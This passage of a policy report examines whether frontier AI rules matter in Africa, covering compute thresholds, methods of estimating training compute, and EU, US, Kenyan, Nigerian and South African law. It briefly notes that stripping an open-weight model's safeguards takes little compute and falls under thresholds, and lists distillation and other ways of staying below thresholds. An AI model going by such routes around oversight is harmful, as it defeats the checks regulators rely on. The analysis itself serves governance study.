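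Compute is a usable substitute for a direct measure of capability because of scaling laws. As developers add training compute, data and parameters, a model's errors in predicting unseen text fall fairly smoothly and predictably. Practical abilities improve less regularly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero in arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who knows a model's training compute therefore has a rough idea of its overall capability, but can't tell whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

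According to the same article, compute is a practical basis for a threshold because developers cannot avoid using it, can estimate the total before training begins, and can show records of it afterwards. The European law relies on such estimates, requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. That may be before training starts, because companies reserve their chips well in advance. A threshold based on the number of users could apply only after release.

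Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities, small companies and individual researchers without the law having to list them. This matters for African developers, who would be among the first to struggle if a law required expensive safety tests for every new model.

### How to estimate training compute

The European Commission describes two methods and accepts either, provided that the developer believes the answer is accurate to within 30 per cent.

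The first method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N) by the length of the run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the share of that speed the run achieves on average (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The last term, utilisation, is well below 100 per cent in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples. One is a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 GPU use. At 989 × 10^12 operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

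The second method starts from the model and applies to most large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter requires for each token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four more are used to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

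Two of the Commission's examples show why the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower threshold. Training one with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just over it.

For the lower threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to adjusting the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it also counts other compute, such as that used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards most of that data. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count towards either threshold. Every operation counts equally, regardless of how many bits its numbers have, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers can reach a threshold sooner on the same machines.

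### What African machines could train

For a site with 2,000 GPUs, it is reasonable to assume a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip, close to the Commission's figure for an H100, and 40 per cent utilisation. The site then performs

2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^17 operations a second.

At this rate, reaching 10^23 operations would take 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours. Reaching the higher European threshold would take a hundred times as long, about 145 days. Reaching the American thresholds would take ten times as long as that, about four years, and the model would be out of date by then.

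The costs in the table use rental prices from the previous section, $2.20 an hour for an H100 on a long reservation abroad and $13.55 in Africa.

| Threshold | GPU hours needed | Time on 2,000 GPUs | Rental cost abroad | Rental cost in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | 35 hours | $150,000 | $940,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 145 days | $15 million | $94 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 4 years | $150 million | $940 million |

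These times depend considerably on the type of chip. Going by Nvidia's server ratings, a B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100. If all 2,000 chips were B200s, the site would need about 64 days for 10^25 FLOP and 21 months for 10^26. Nvidia's ratings can't be used directly in the formula, though, because they assume 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some calculations, and most training runs achieve far less.

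Tunisia's research server, which has eight A100 chips, would need more than three years to reach 10^23 FLOP at the Commission's speed for that chip. Morocco's research computer Toubkal, with its added GPUs, would take about five months to reach 10^23 and 44 years to reach 10^25. In practice, an African developer would need a commercial site to pass 10^25.

If the 12,000 GPUs in Cassava's full plan were H100s in one building, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. But Cassava intends to divide them among five countries. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, and ordinary long-distance connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre, so the sites would probably serve separate customers rather than train one model together.

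The UNDP-led estimate of African demand, 7 million GPU hours, comes to 10^25 FLOP at the same speed and utilisation. All the training it covers would use about as much compute as training a single model at the EU's higher threshold.

#### How far African models are from the thresholds

InkubaLM, a language model that the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, has about 0.4 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 2.4 billion tokens, of which 1.9 billion were in five African languages and the rest in English and French. One pass through this data takes

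6 × 0.4 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^9 ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

This is about 1/17,000 of the lower European threshold. In theory, a single H100 could do the work in about four hours, and the whole Cape Town site could do it in under eight seconds. Even if the developers trained on the data ten times over, the total would remain far below any threshold.

The dataset is small partly because little digital text exists in African languages. A model with one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, some 7,000 times as many as InkubaLM had. An African developer could reach that number with public collections of web text, but most of it would be in English and other widely written languages. The shortage of data therefore severely limits a large Hausa or isiXhosa model, but limits a general model built in Cape Town much less.

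A well-funded African team could realistically reach the lower threshold. It would need a good dataset and either $150,000 to rent chips abroad or a couple of days using most of Cassava's site. The Commission's example, which uses 370,000 GPU hours, would take about eight days at the site. Such a model could count as general-purpose under European law, but its provider would have only the lighter duties.

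Passing 10^25 FLOP is much less likely. At 2.5 kW per GPU the site would draw only about 5 MW, so power would not be the obstacle. But Cassava would have to turn away its other customers for five months, and the final run is only part of the compute a developer needs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes in its forecast that 40 per cent of AI compute goes to training released models and the rest to research experiments, inference and other uses. A first-time developer would also need engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for months, which few people anywhere have done.

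It is also hard to see who would pay. Kumar and Manning put the largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An African company could spend between $15 million and $94 million on chips alone and still use only a fifth of the compute Google used three years ago. Better training methods would make up some of the difference, but the company could download a strong open-weight model for free and spend the money adapting it.

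The American revenue tests would spare a start-up like Lelapa AI from the fullest duties, but not the telecoms groups MTN and Vodacom, which each have annual revenues of several billion dollars, well over the $500 million threshold. Like every other African company, MTN and Vodacom fall outside these laws because they have not trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. For the largest African companies, this is as much a commercial choice as a lack of means, although the $940 million that such a training run would cost at African rental prices would be a very large sum even for them.

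### Why a frontier law needs no local developer

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one based outside the EU. A provider does this by supplying the model to customers in Europe in the course of business, even for free. An American company that trains in Texas and sells subscriptions in Paris has the same duties as a French company that trains in France. The argument that frontier regulation is irrelevant in Africa depends on the opposite assumption, that such a law binds only companies that train models in the country.

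The European Commission lists many ways to place a model on the market, including selling access through a programming interface, uploading the weights to a public repository, and building the model into a phone app that people in Europe can install. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that a model may be covered even if its developer never releases it. The Commission's list includes, for example, an in-house model that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU.

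African companies can therefore fall under the European law without training anything. Suppose an American developer supplies a general-purpose model to a software company in Lagos, which builds it into a product that it sells in Germany. Under the guidelines, the model itself then counts as placed on the EU market. The American developer is normally the model's provider, but if it has clearly excluded use in Europe, for example in its contract, the Lagos company becomes the provider. The Lagos company's duties would then include producing technical documentation for a model it did not build and, if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, carrying out safety evaluations.

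An African developer that trained its own model above 10^23 FLOP and offered it in the EU would also be a provider. It would have to appoint a representative there before release, unless it published the model under an open licence and the model posed no systemic risk. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify. Even an open-source developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

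New York's law also covers models trained elsewhere. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, so offering a model to New Yorkers is enough. California's SB 53 is less explicit. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, but does not say where the training must happen. The developer must publish a report on a model when releasing it. The state could presumably enforce this only against a company with some connection to California, such as an office or customers there, but the definition does not say what connection is enough.

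A Kenyan or Ghanaian law could use a market trigger in the same way, for example by covering any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP that a company offers to customers in the country. At present it would bind foreign developers and no African ones. This answers one part of the argument that regulation is irrelevant, because the law would apply to some companies from its first day. It is unclear whether those companies would comply, or whether the country would gain anything that European rules do not already provide.

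A market trigger also leaves some models uncovered. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to a model available only elsewhere, such as in China. If a Chinese developer offered a model in Ethiopia and Tanzania but not in Europe, the AI Act would not require any testing. African governments therefore can't assume that every frontier model on their markets has been subject to another regulator's requirements.

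### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

African developers are much more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch, so the rules on modified models affect more of them than the thresholds do. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original's training compute.

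Compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so a company that retrains all of a model's parameters passes the one-third threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Training an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 2.4 × 10^23. If a Nigerian company fine-tunes that model on one billion tokens of Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, it uses about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 5,000 times less than the threshold. To become a provider, it would need 5 trillion tokens, far more text than anyone has collected in those languages.

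Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The Cape Town site would need 48 days to reach the first figure and 12 hours to reach the second, so a large African project could in principle exceed either.

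Someone who becomes the provider of a modified ordinary model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full duties for systemic risk and must notify the Commission. A Commission spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that businesses making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the test.

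Fine-tuning through a developer's own service is harder to classify. When a Kenyan bank uploads examples to an American company's website to customise a closed model, the bank never has the weights. The guidelines say that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, which suggests that the American company would often remain responsible.

California's earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a simpler rule. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Cape Town site would have needed more than a year to do that much computation.

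Both rules spare small developers, but they can miss dangerous changes. Removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes far less compute than teaching it a new language, and would reach neither threshold. The European criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, but it would first have to find out who modified the model.

### Is compute still a good measure?

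Critics of thresholds argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. One reason is that training has become more efficient. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. After three years at that rate, a developer could match the results of an earlier 10^25 FLOP run with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which Cassava's site could complete in nine days. An African developer could then produce a model with abilities that European lawmakers once associated with systemic risk, while staying well below the threshold.

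Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more compute for each answer, such as by reasoning at greater length or producing many answers and choosing the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that none of the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code addresses this. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that relies on inference. These numbers are illustrative rather than experimental, but it is well established that using more compute for each answer can reduce the training needed. The Cape Town site could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

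Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission's method doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model, so a distilled model can have abilities that took a lot of compute to develop and still have a low total. Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identify other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

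Defenders of thresholds accept much of this but reply that a threshold only has to identify the models worth testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and that regulators restrict a model only if the tests give them a reason to. The article argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, even if they later appear in smaller ones. Without a threshold, regulators would have to demand costly tests from every developer or find another way to choose which models to test. Transformer considers the number of users and the money spent even worse guides to a model's abilities.

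The defenders of compute thresholds have the better case on where new dangers first appear. Their case is weaker on what happens afterwards, and *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* deliberately leaves aside whether thresholds should eventually fall as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models. That later stage may matter more to an African government, because people there, including criminals, can run small models on cheap hardware. Thresholds also do nothing about racial bias or fake sexual images, as Transformer acknowledges, and many of the AI harms that African policymakers discuss are of this kind.

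Some criticisms of compute thresholds apply more to American law than to European law. California's threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model, so the law doesn't cover a model below 10^26 FLOP, however capable it is. The European Commission can designate a model even if it is below the EU threshold. The Commission's broader compute total also includes fine-tuning and any other training that adjusts the parameters before release, such as the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Neither law counts the compute that customers use after release.

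A fixed threshold covers more models each year as chips improve. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi expected tens more to pass the European threshold within months. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review was among the Commission's priorities for that year. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, though it can do so without a new law.

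If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Cassava's present site would need four years to reach it, the same as for the American thresholds. Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and estimate that it would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. If the largest run used 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and the largest runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, this threshold would reach about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027, which would take Cape Town's 2,000 GPUs eight years to reach.

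## What African laws and drafts regulate instead

African lawmakers have mostly regulated personal data and the uses of AI, rather than the training of models. These rules can still apply to a frontier developer, because a chatbot it sells under its own name is an AI system and because people type personal information into it. How far the rules apply depends on their wording. Kenya offers the most to examine, with a full AI bill, a court case and official guidance, all from 2026.

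### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, Senate Bill No. 4 of 2026, would create an independent AI Commissioner with powers to inspect systems, demand records and issue orders. The bill was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest*.

The bill sorts AI systems into four risk tiers. It would ban systems of "unacceptable risk", which it describes only as those that "pose severe threats". The high-risk tier covers systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The two lower tiers cover moderate and negligible risks. The law firm Oraro, which has published the clauses with its comments, asks the drafters to define each tier because vague categories could confuse the industry.

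The list of sectors doesn't settle which systems are high-risk, because another clause reserves the term for systems that seriously threaten people's health, safety or basic rights, or the welfare of society, "as prescribed by regulations". EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) notes that the responsible minister would set the detailed scope in those regulations, on the Commissioner's recommendation. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Latif, 2026), a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, gives the example of a borrower refused a mobile loan by a scoring system. Until the regulations exist, nobody can say whether the bill's explainability duty for high-risk systems covers that borrower.

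Classifying by sector works reasonably well for software with a single job, but badly for a frontier chatbot, which can draft a hotel menu, mark an essay and suggest a diagnosis. Only the last two uses fall in a listed sector. An irrigation app could count as high-risk because agriculture is on the list, even if its worst mistake would only waste some water. A danger that comes from the model itself, such as an ability to help with cyberattacks, has no obvious place in the scheme.

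The bill leaves some room to add one. The Commissioner would classify systems by their risk to safety and societal welfare, among other things, and the minister could set detailed criteria by regulation. Kenya could therefore try to bring powerful general-purpose systems into the high-risk tier without passing another law, perhaps even through a compute threshold. But the duties in that tier suit a frontier developer poorly. They include nothing like the European requirements to publish a summary of training content or report serious incidents, and the only stricter tier is a ban.

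#### Who would have duties

The Kenyan bill's definition of a provider closely follows the European one, but it covers only AI systems, while the European definition also covers general-purpose AI models. A company that sells a finished chatbot under its own brand arguably fits the Kenyan definition, but one that only supplies a model for others to build on does not.

The bill excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, as the European law does. It also defines generative AI as systems that can produce text, images, audio, video or other content. That covers every frontier chatbot, but the bill uses the definition mainly to define "synthetic media", such as a fabricated video of a politician, for which it has rules on consent and harm.

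Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have the same duties. Before deployment, they would have to assess the system's risks and its effects on human rights, and put safeguards in place, including human oversight. They would also have to make the system's decisions explainable, comply with the Data Protection Act, attend to accuracy and cybersecurity, and keep records of inputs, outputs, training datasets and performance for at least five years.

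The list applies to "a provider or deployer", without dividing the work between them. A Kenyan school can record what its pupils typed into a chatbot, but it can't record the training data of a closed American model, which it has never seen. The European law avoids much of this difficulty by giving providers and deployers separate lists.

Some duties would apply at every level of risk. Providers and deployers of any AI system would have to tell users and affected people the system's purpose and limitations, how far it makes decisions automatically, and what they have done about bias. Anyone who "designs or deploys" a system would have to make it enhance human capabilities "rather than replace" them, and provide for human oversight of critical decisions. If a system is likely to affect employment, its provider or deployer would have to assess the job losses and take steps such as retraining.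 Taken literally, these clauses would apply to a frontier developer that sells a chatbot in Kenya.

Drafting errors make the bill harder to rely on. One clause requires a "user" to offer people a human review of important automated decisions. For a loan decision, the drafters presumably meant the lender. But the bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, so as written, a rejected borrower would owe this safeguard to other people.

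The Kenyan bill addresses compute only indirectly and does not use it as a sign of what a model can do. The Commissioner would promote "equitable access" to AI infrastructure and publish ethical guidelines that address energy consumption and carbon footprint.

#### Does the bill reach foreign developers?

The bill has no provision on foundation models, the large models on which others build applications. Latif calls this its "single most significant structural gap". If a Kenyan bank builds a credit-scoring system on a language model developed abroad, the bank has the duties of a high-risk deployer, but the model's developer has none. The bill does not cover decisions about training data or the values built into the model, although these affect every product built on it.

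This is right for a model that reaches Kenya inside another company's product. It is less certain for a chatbot that the developer sells directly, and a Kenyan court could decide either way. Latif reads the definitions as assuming that a provider has some presence in Kenya, because powers such as entering premises can only be used against someone who is there. But a duty can exist even if it is hard to enforce, and the definition of a provider does not mention residence. A stronger argument for Latif's reading is that the EU's AI Act expressly covers providers established abroad, while the Kenyan bill appears to have no equivalent provision.

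Latif prefers South Korea's AI law, which has been in force since January 2026. It places disclosure and accountability duties on operators of "high-impact" services, including foreign operators whose services Koreans use. A similar sentence about foreign operators in the Kenyan bill would remove most of the doubt about whether it covers chatbots sold directly to users. The bill would need another definition to cover models inside other companies' products.

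#### Where the bill stands

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. The Senate's technology committee was supposed to report on it by 2 May. In August, the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo still listed it as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote (*The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, 2026). In October, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee had rejected it. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy.

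According to Ngugi, the committee thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing paperwork would push local developers out of a young market. This account of the committee's reasons calls for some caution, because Ngugi also describes the bill as including fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, and neither is in the clauses that Oraro reproduces. However, others had raised similar concerns, including the law firm Bowmans, which questioned whether the Commissioner's powers were proportionate and warned of inconsistent enforcement.

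Senators had already shown interest in doing more to promote AI. Mzalendo's *Senate Hansard* (2026) records a 26 March motion requesting a policy from the technology ministry "to promote Artificial Intelligence and emerging technologies". One reason given was that the lack of a comprehensive framework might hold back start-ups.

### What already applies in Kenya

In February 2026, three Kenyans who wanted faster action, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, asked the High Court in Kerugoya to stop the government from deploying or authorising "high-risk" AI systems and to make it publish a draft national AI policy framework. They argued that existing law did not specifically cover matters such as algorithmic discrimination, and that deepfakes threatened the general election due in August 2027, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*.

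Judge Edward Muriithi agreed that the case was urgent but declined to halt any AI systems before hearing from the government, because the requested order had a "wide reach". Walter (2026), in *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*, gives the hearing date as 19 February, which was also the day the bill was published. The petitioners had sued the state, so even a complete victory at that stage would have bound ministries rather than the companies that train models.

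Kenya's binding rules on personal data come closer to regulating frontier developers than the AI bill does. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, explains how the Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to AI. It covers anyone who develops, deploys or buys AI systems that process the personal data of people located in Kenya, wherever the chips are.

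The note defines a "foundation model provider" as an entity that develops or provides a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. It uses the term mainly in instructing organisations to write down who is responsible for what. More significantly, its list of high-risk applications includes generative AI platforms alongside credit scoring and health diagnostics. The Office expects an impact assessment, human review of automated decisions and regular audits for everything on the list. Generative platforms also need an audit of the personal data in their training sets and checks on whether their answers reveal any of that data.

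The note could therefore apply to a frontier developer at the training stage. A company that trains a model on Kenyans' social media posts needs a lawful basis, and the Office does not consider public availability sufficient by itself. Latif argued in March that the Act was a poor fit for machine learning because developers train models on data people gave for other purposes, and the models then produce new inferences about those people. The July note addresses part of this criticism. It treats such inferences as personal data when they concern an identifiable person, and it requires the training purpose to be compatible with the original one or to have new legal authority.

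All of these duties concern people's data and decisions about them. A model that never revealed Kenyans' personal details but gave users working instructions for making a pathogen could still fully comply with the note.

### A frontier chatbot in a Nairobi clinic

Suppose a small private clinic in Nairobi pays for accounts on a chatbot that an American company trained and runs on its own servers. Nurses type in symptoms, and the chatbot suggests what to check. One day it suggests malaria for a child who has meningitis, and the nurse sends the child home. Suppose also that the bill has passed unchanged and the regulations place healthcare tools in the high-risk tier.

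As a deployer, the clinic would have to assess the chatbot's risks and human rights effects before the first patient used it, and arrange for a qualified person to be able to overrule it. It would also have to tell patients about the chatbot and its limitations, and keep five years of records. If the chatbot was likely to eliminate a clerk's job, the clinic would have to do a workforce assessment too. Using the chatbot without the risk assessment would be a crime. The bill requires the Commissioner to review risk assessments only in the public sector, so the requirement would cover a county hospital but not this clinic.

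The developer's position is much less clear. If the bill covers foreign companies, the developer is the provider of an AI system and owes at least the general disclosures. But it may not be the provider of a *high-risk* system, since it offers the same chatbot to hotels and schools and may have warned customers not to rely on it for medical decisions. Under the European law, a customer that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider. The Kenyan bill has no such rule, so the developer might owe all of the high-risk duties because of a clinic it doesn't know about, or none of them.

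If a Nairobi software company builds a triage assistant on the American model and sells it to the clinic under its own brand, the software company becomes the provider and the bill no longer covers the model's developer. Latif describes a longer chain, in which a company trains a diagnostic model in the United States, fine-tunes it in Ireland and supplies it through a Dutch entity to a Kenyan technology company. The Kenyan company answers for a diagnostic error, although only the developer could have corrected the model.

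| Task | Clinic subscribes to the chatbot | Clinic buys a local product built on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and human rights effects before use | clinic, perhaps also developer | clinic and software company |
| Tell patients about the system and its limits | clinic, perhaps also developer | clinic and software company |
| Keep records of questions and answers | clinic, perhaps also developer | clinic and software company |
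| Keep records of the model's training data | clinic on paper, perhaps also developer | clinic and software company on paper |
| File an annual compliance report | developer, if it is a high-risk provider | software company |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities unrelated to the clinic | nobody expressly | nobody |
| Report a serious incident promptly | nobody | nobody |

The bottom two rows are the core of a frontier law. The bill would not require the clinic to tell the Commissioner about the missed meningitis, or the developer to tell other clinics. It also doesn't clearly cover updates. The bill requires the clinic's risk assessment only "before deployment", but the developer may replace the model overnight, and the clinic might not notice the change.

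Under the bill, the child's family could complain to the Commissioner but could not sue for damages. Latif considers this a serious weakness, because most injuries from AI are civil wrongs rather than crimes. The family could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the clinic, but they might struggle to prove what part the chatbot played.

If the mother had instead used her own phone to ask the same chatbot about the symptoms, there would be no deployer, because the bill excludes personal use. Any duty would fall on the developer, who would probably only have to state the product's purpose and limits in general terms.

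Since the bill has stalled, for now the clinic must follow the data protection rules. Health data is sensitive, so the clinic needs the patient's explicit consent or another specific legal basis. It must also carry out an impact assessment, sign a data-processing agreement if the developer handles the data on its behalf, and establish a lawful basis for sending the data abroad. If a breach at the developer exposes patients' details and puts them at risk, the developer must tell the clinic within 48 hours, and the clinic must tell the Office within 72 hours of learning of it.

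The guidance note has a similar example, in which a hospital network obtains documents on a model's design and explainability before signing a contract. A large hospital group might manage that, but a clinic with six nurses would almost certainly have to accept the developer's standard terms or do without the product. The Office expects organisations to reassess privacy risks when someone retrains the model, which goes further than the bill, but this too depends on the developer announcing the change.

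### Nigeria's competing proposals

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, still a proposal at the end of 2025, covers electronic transactions and digital public services as well as AI. Its AI provisions also set duties by level of risk, with the heaviest on sensitive uses such as finance, public administration and surveillance. The bill would give regulatory powers to the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the federal body that already oversees government technology projects.

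Critics object that the bill has no category for foundation models. The effect is much the same as in Kenya. A Lagos hospital's triage system could be classified as high-risk because of how the hospital uses it, but the underlying model would have no classification of its own. If forty Nigerian companies built products on one faulty model, NITDA would have forty systems to examine and no clear power to start with the model itself.

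A separate proposal would require foreign technology firms to store data in Nigeria and pay 2 per cent of their Nigerian revenue into a fund. This is closer to a market trigger than anything in the risk tiers, because it applies to companies that earn money from Nigerians wherever they train their models. But it requires money and local storage, not safety measures. A developer with $50 million in Nigerian subscriptions would pay $1 million a year and could comply without testing its model in Yoruba or any other language. A developer that offered its chatbot for free and had no Nigerian revenue would pay nothing into the fund.

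Local storage would also do little to change who controls a model. A developer could keep Nigerians' conversations on servers in Lagos and still run the model in Virginia. If the rule also required the model to run in Nigeria, the shortage of GPUs there would make it hard to comply with.

As in Kenya, the rules already in force in Nigeria concern personal data. The Data Protection Act of 2023 restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, and can apply to organisations abroad that process the data of people in Nigeria.

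### South Africa's withdrawn draft

On 10 April 2026 the South African government gazetted a draft national AI policy for public comment. It withdrew the draft before the end of the month because the text cited sources that did not exist. The episode damaged the government's credibility on AI but removed no legal protection. A policy guides ministers and officials, and Parliament would have needed to pass a law to give companies new duties.

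The department's earlier framework, from 2024, lists digital infrastructure, including supercomputing, among the things South Africa needs to build, along with skills and research. It also has headings for safety and security, fairness and human control. These are aims for the state and for industry in general, and the framework sets no separate duties for companies that train the most capable models.

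South Africa's binding rule is also in its data law. Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions that are based solely on automated profiling and have legal or other substantial effects on a person. A Johannesburg bank that let a chatbot refuse loans could break this rule.

### The African Union and other states

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy, subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity", in July 2024. The strategy treats computing infrastructure, like data and skills, mainly as something member states lack and should invest in. It places safety under a broader aim of minimising risks and encourages technical standards for safe and secure systems.

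The strategy addresses governments, so a developer can't breach it. Its influence depends on what member states write into their own laws. A ministry that followed it closely could produce a bill much like Kenya's, but it could also go further, because the strategy's aim of minimising risks doesn't limit governments to regulating how AI is used.

Rwanda, Egypt and Morocco have also concentrated on policy. Rwanda's 2023 national AI policy makes compute capacity a priority, as part of a plan to attract and use AI. Egypt's charter for responsible AI, published the same year, sets principles for developers and users but no penalties for ignoring them. Morocco has been preparing a broad digital law. Neither Morocco's AI strategy nor Egypt's by itself requires a frontier developer to test a model before offering it in the country.

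## The case for leaving frontier rules aside, and the replies to it

African officials seldom explain why their drafts leave out frontier developers. The case for doing so comes partly from ministers and regulators discussing AI rules in general and partly from lawyers and company executives, and some of it can only be inferred from what the drafts omit. It has four premises, any one of which a government could accept while rejecting the others: an African state has no frontier developers to regulate, its regulators have few staff and more urgent work, early rules would deter investors and local builders, and a country needs to acquire computers before it needs controls on them.

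### Nobody to regulate

The closest official statement of this premise comes from Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, then South Africa's communications minister. In *Remarks on artificial intelligence (AI) regulation while encouraging innovation*, a speech to African ministers in Windhoek in the early 2020s, Ntshavheni wondered whether the continent could "even begin determining AI regulations" and asked, "What will we be regulating?" The speech was about AI in general. It cited a Stanford study as showing that superhuman robots were not even possible, so it hardly addressed the risks of very capable models.

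The version of the argument about frontier developers is an inference from the drafts. Kenya's bill borrows Europe's risk tiers and much of its definition of a provider, but not its rules on general-purpose models. The drafters may have thought Kenya had no companies those rules would apply to. They may also have worked from the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no such rules.

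The premise describes African industry correctly, but people often confuse having no frontier developer to supervise with having no interest in how frontier models behave. Ghana has no frontier developer, yet people used ChatGPT to try to influence its presidential election. Whether OpenAI looks for such campaigns matters to Ghana wherever OpenAI trains its models. A law that applies to any company offering its models in a country's market could also bind OpenAI from abroad.

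Some officials want a say in frontier AI rules even though they accept that their country has no frontier developer. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's digital economy minister, attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. He told African Business (*Bosun Tijani*, 2024) that Nigeria might be "late to the frontier" but was taking part in talks on governing it, because "once it is built, it is going to affect all of us". He also warned against being too scared of AI to use it.

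South African President Cyril Ramaphosa went further at the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. In *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, he said that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government authority. He listed dangers that the developers themselves describe, including advanced cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and systems that people may struggle to control. South Africa proposed that BRICS set up a body for independent scientific evaluation of AI. According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), the proposal also includes mandatory reporting of serious incidents and safeguards that grow stronger as capability increases.

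These are close to the duties in European and American frontier laws. A speech is weak evidence of commitment, however, and South Africa has not put any such duties in its own law. It had withdrawn its draft AI policy five months before the speech.

Ramaphosa compared AI to aviation and medicines, which helps to separate the two claims. Zambia builds no airliners, but it has good reason to care whether the ones landing in Lusaka are safe. But its aviation authority doesn't repeat the manufacturer's tests, since small countries mostly rely on the authority that certified the design. The comparison shows that an importing country needs good rules to exist somewhere, but leaves open how much it should add itself.

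### Influence over how developers build models

Some researchers also doubt that countries without frontier developers are powerless to influence AI development. In a 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues argue that some countries in the Global South could play more than a marginal part in preventing a worldwide AI catastrophe by hosting the computers used for training, supplying human feedback, controlling what people do with open models, and shaping international rules. Their main examples are India and Singapore, and they also name Brazil. Each route depends on conditions that African countries meet to very different degrees.

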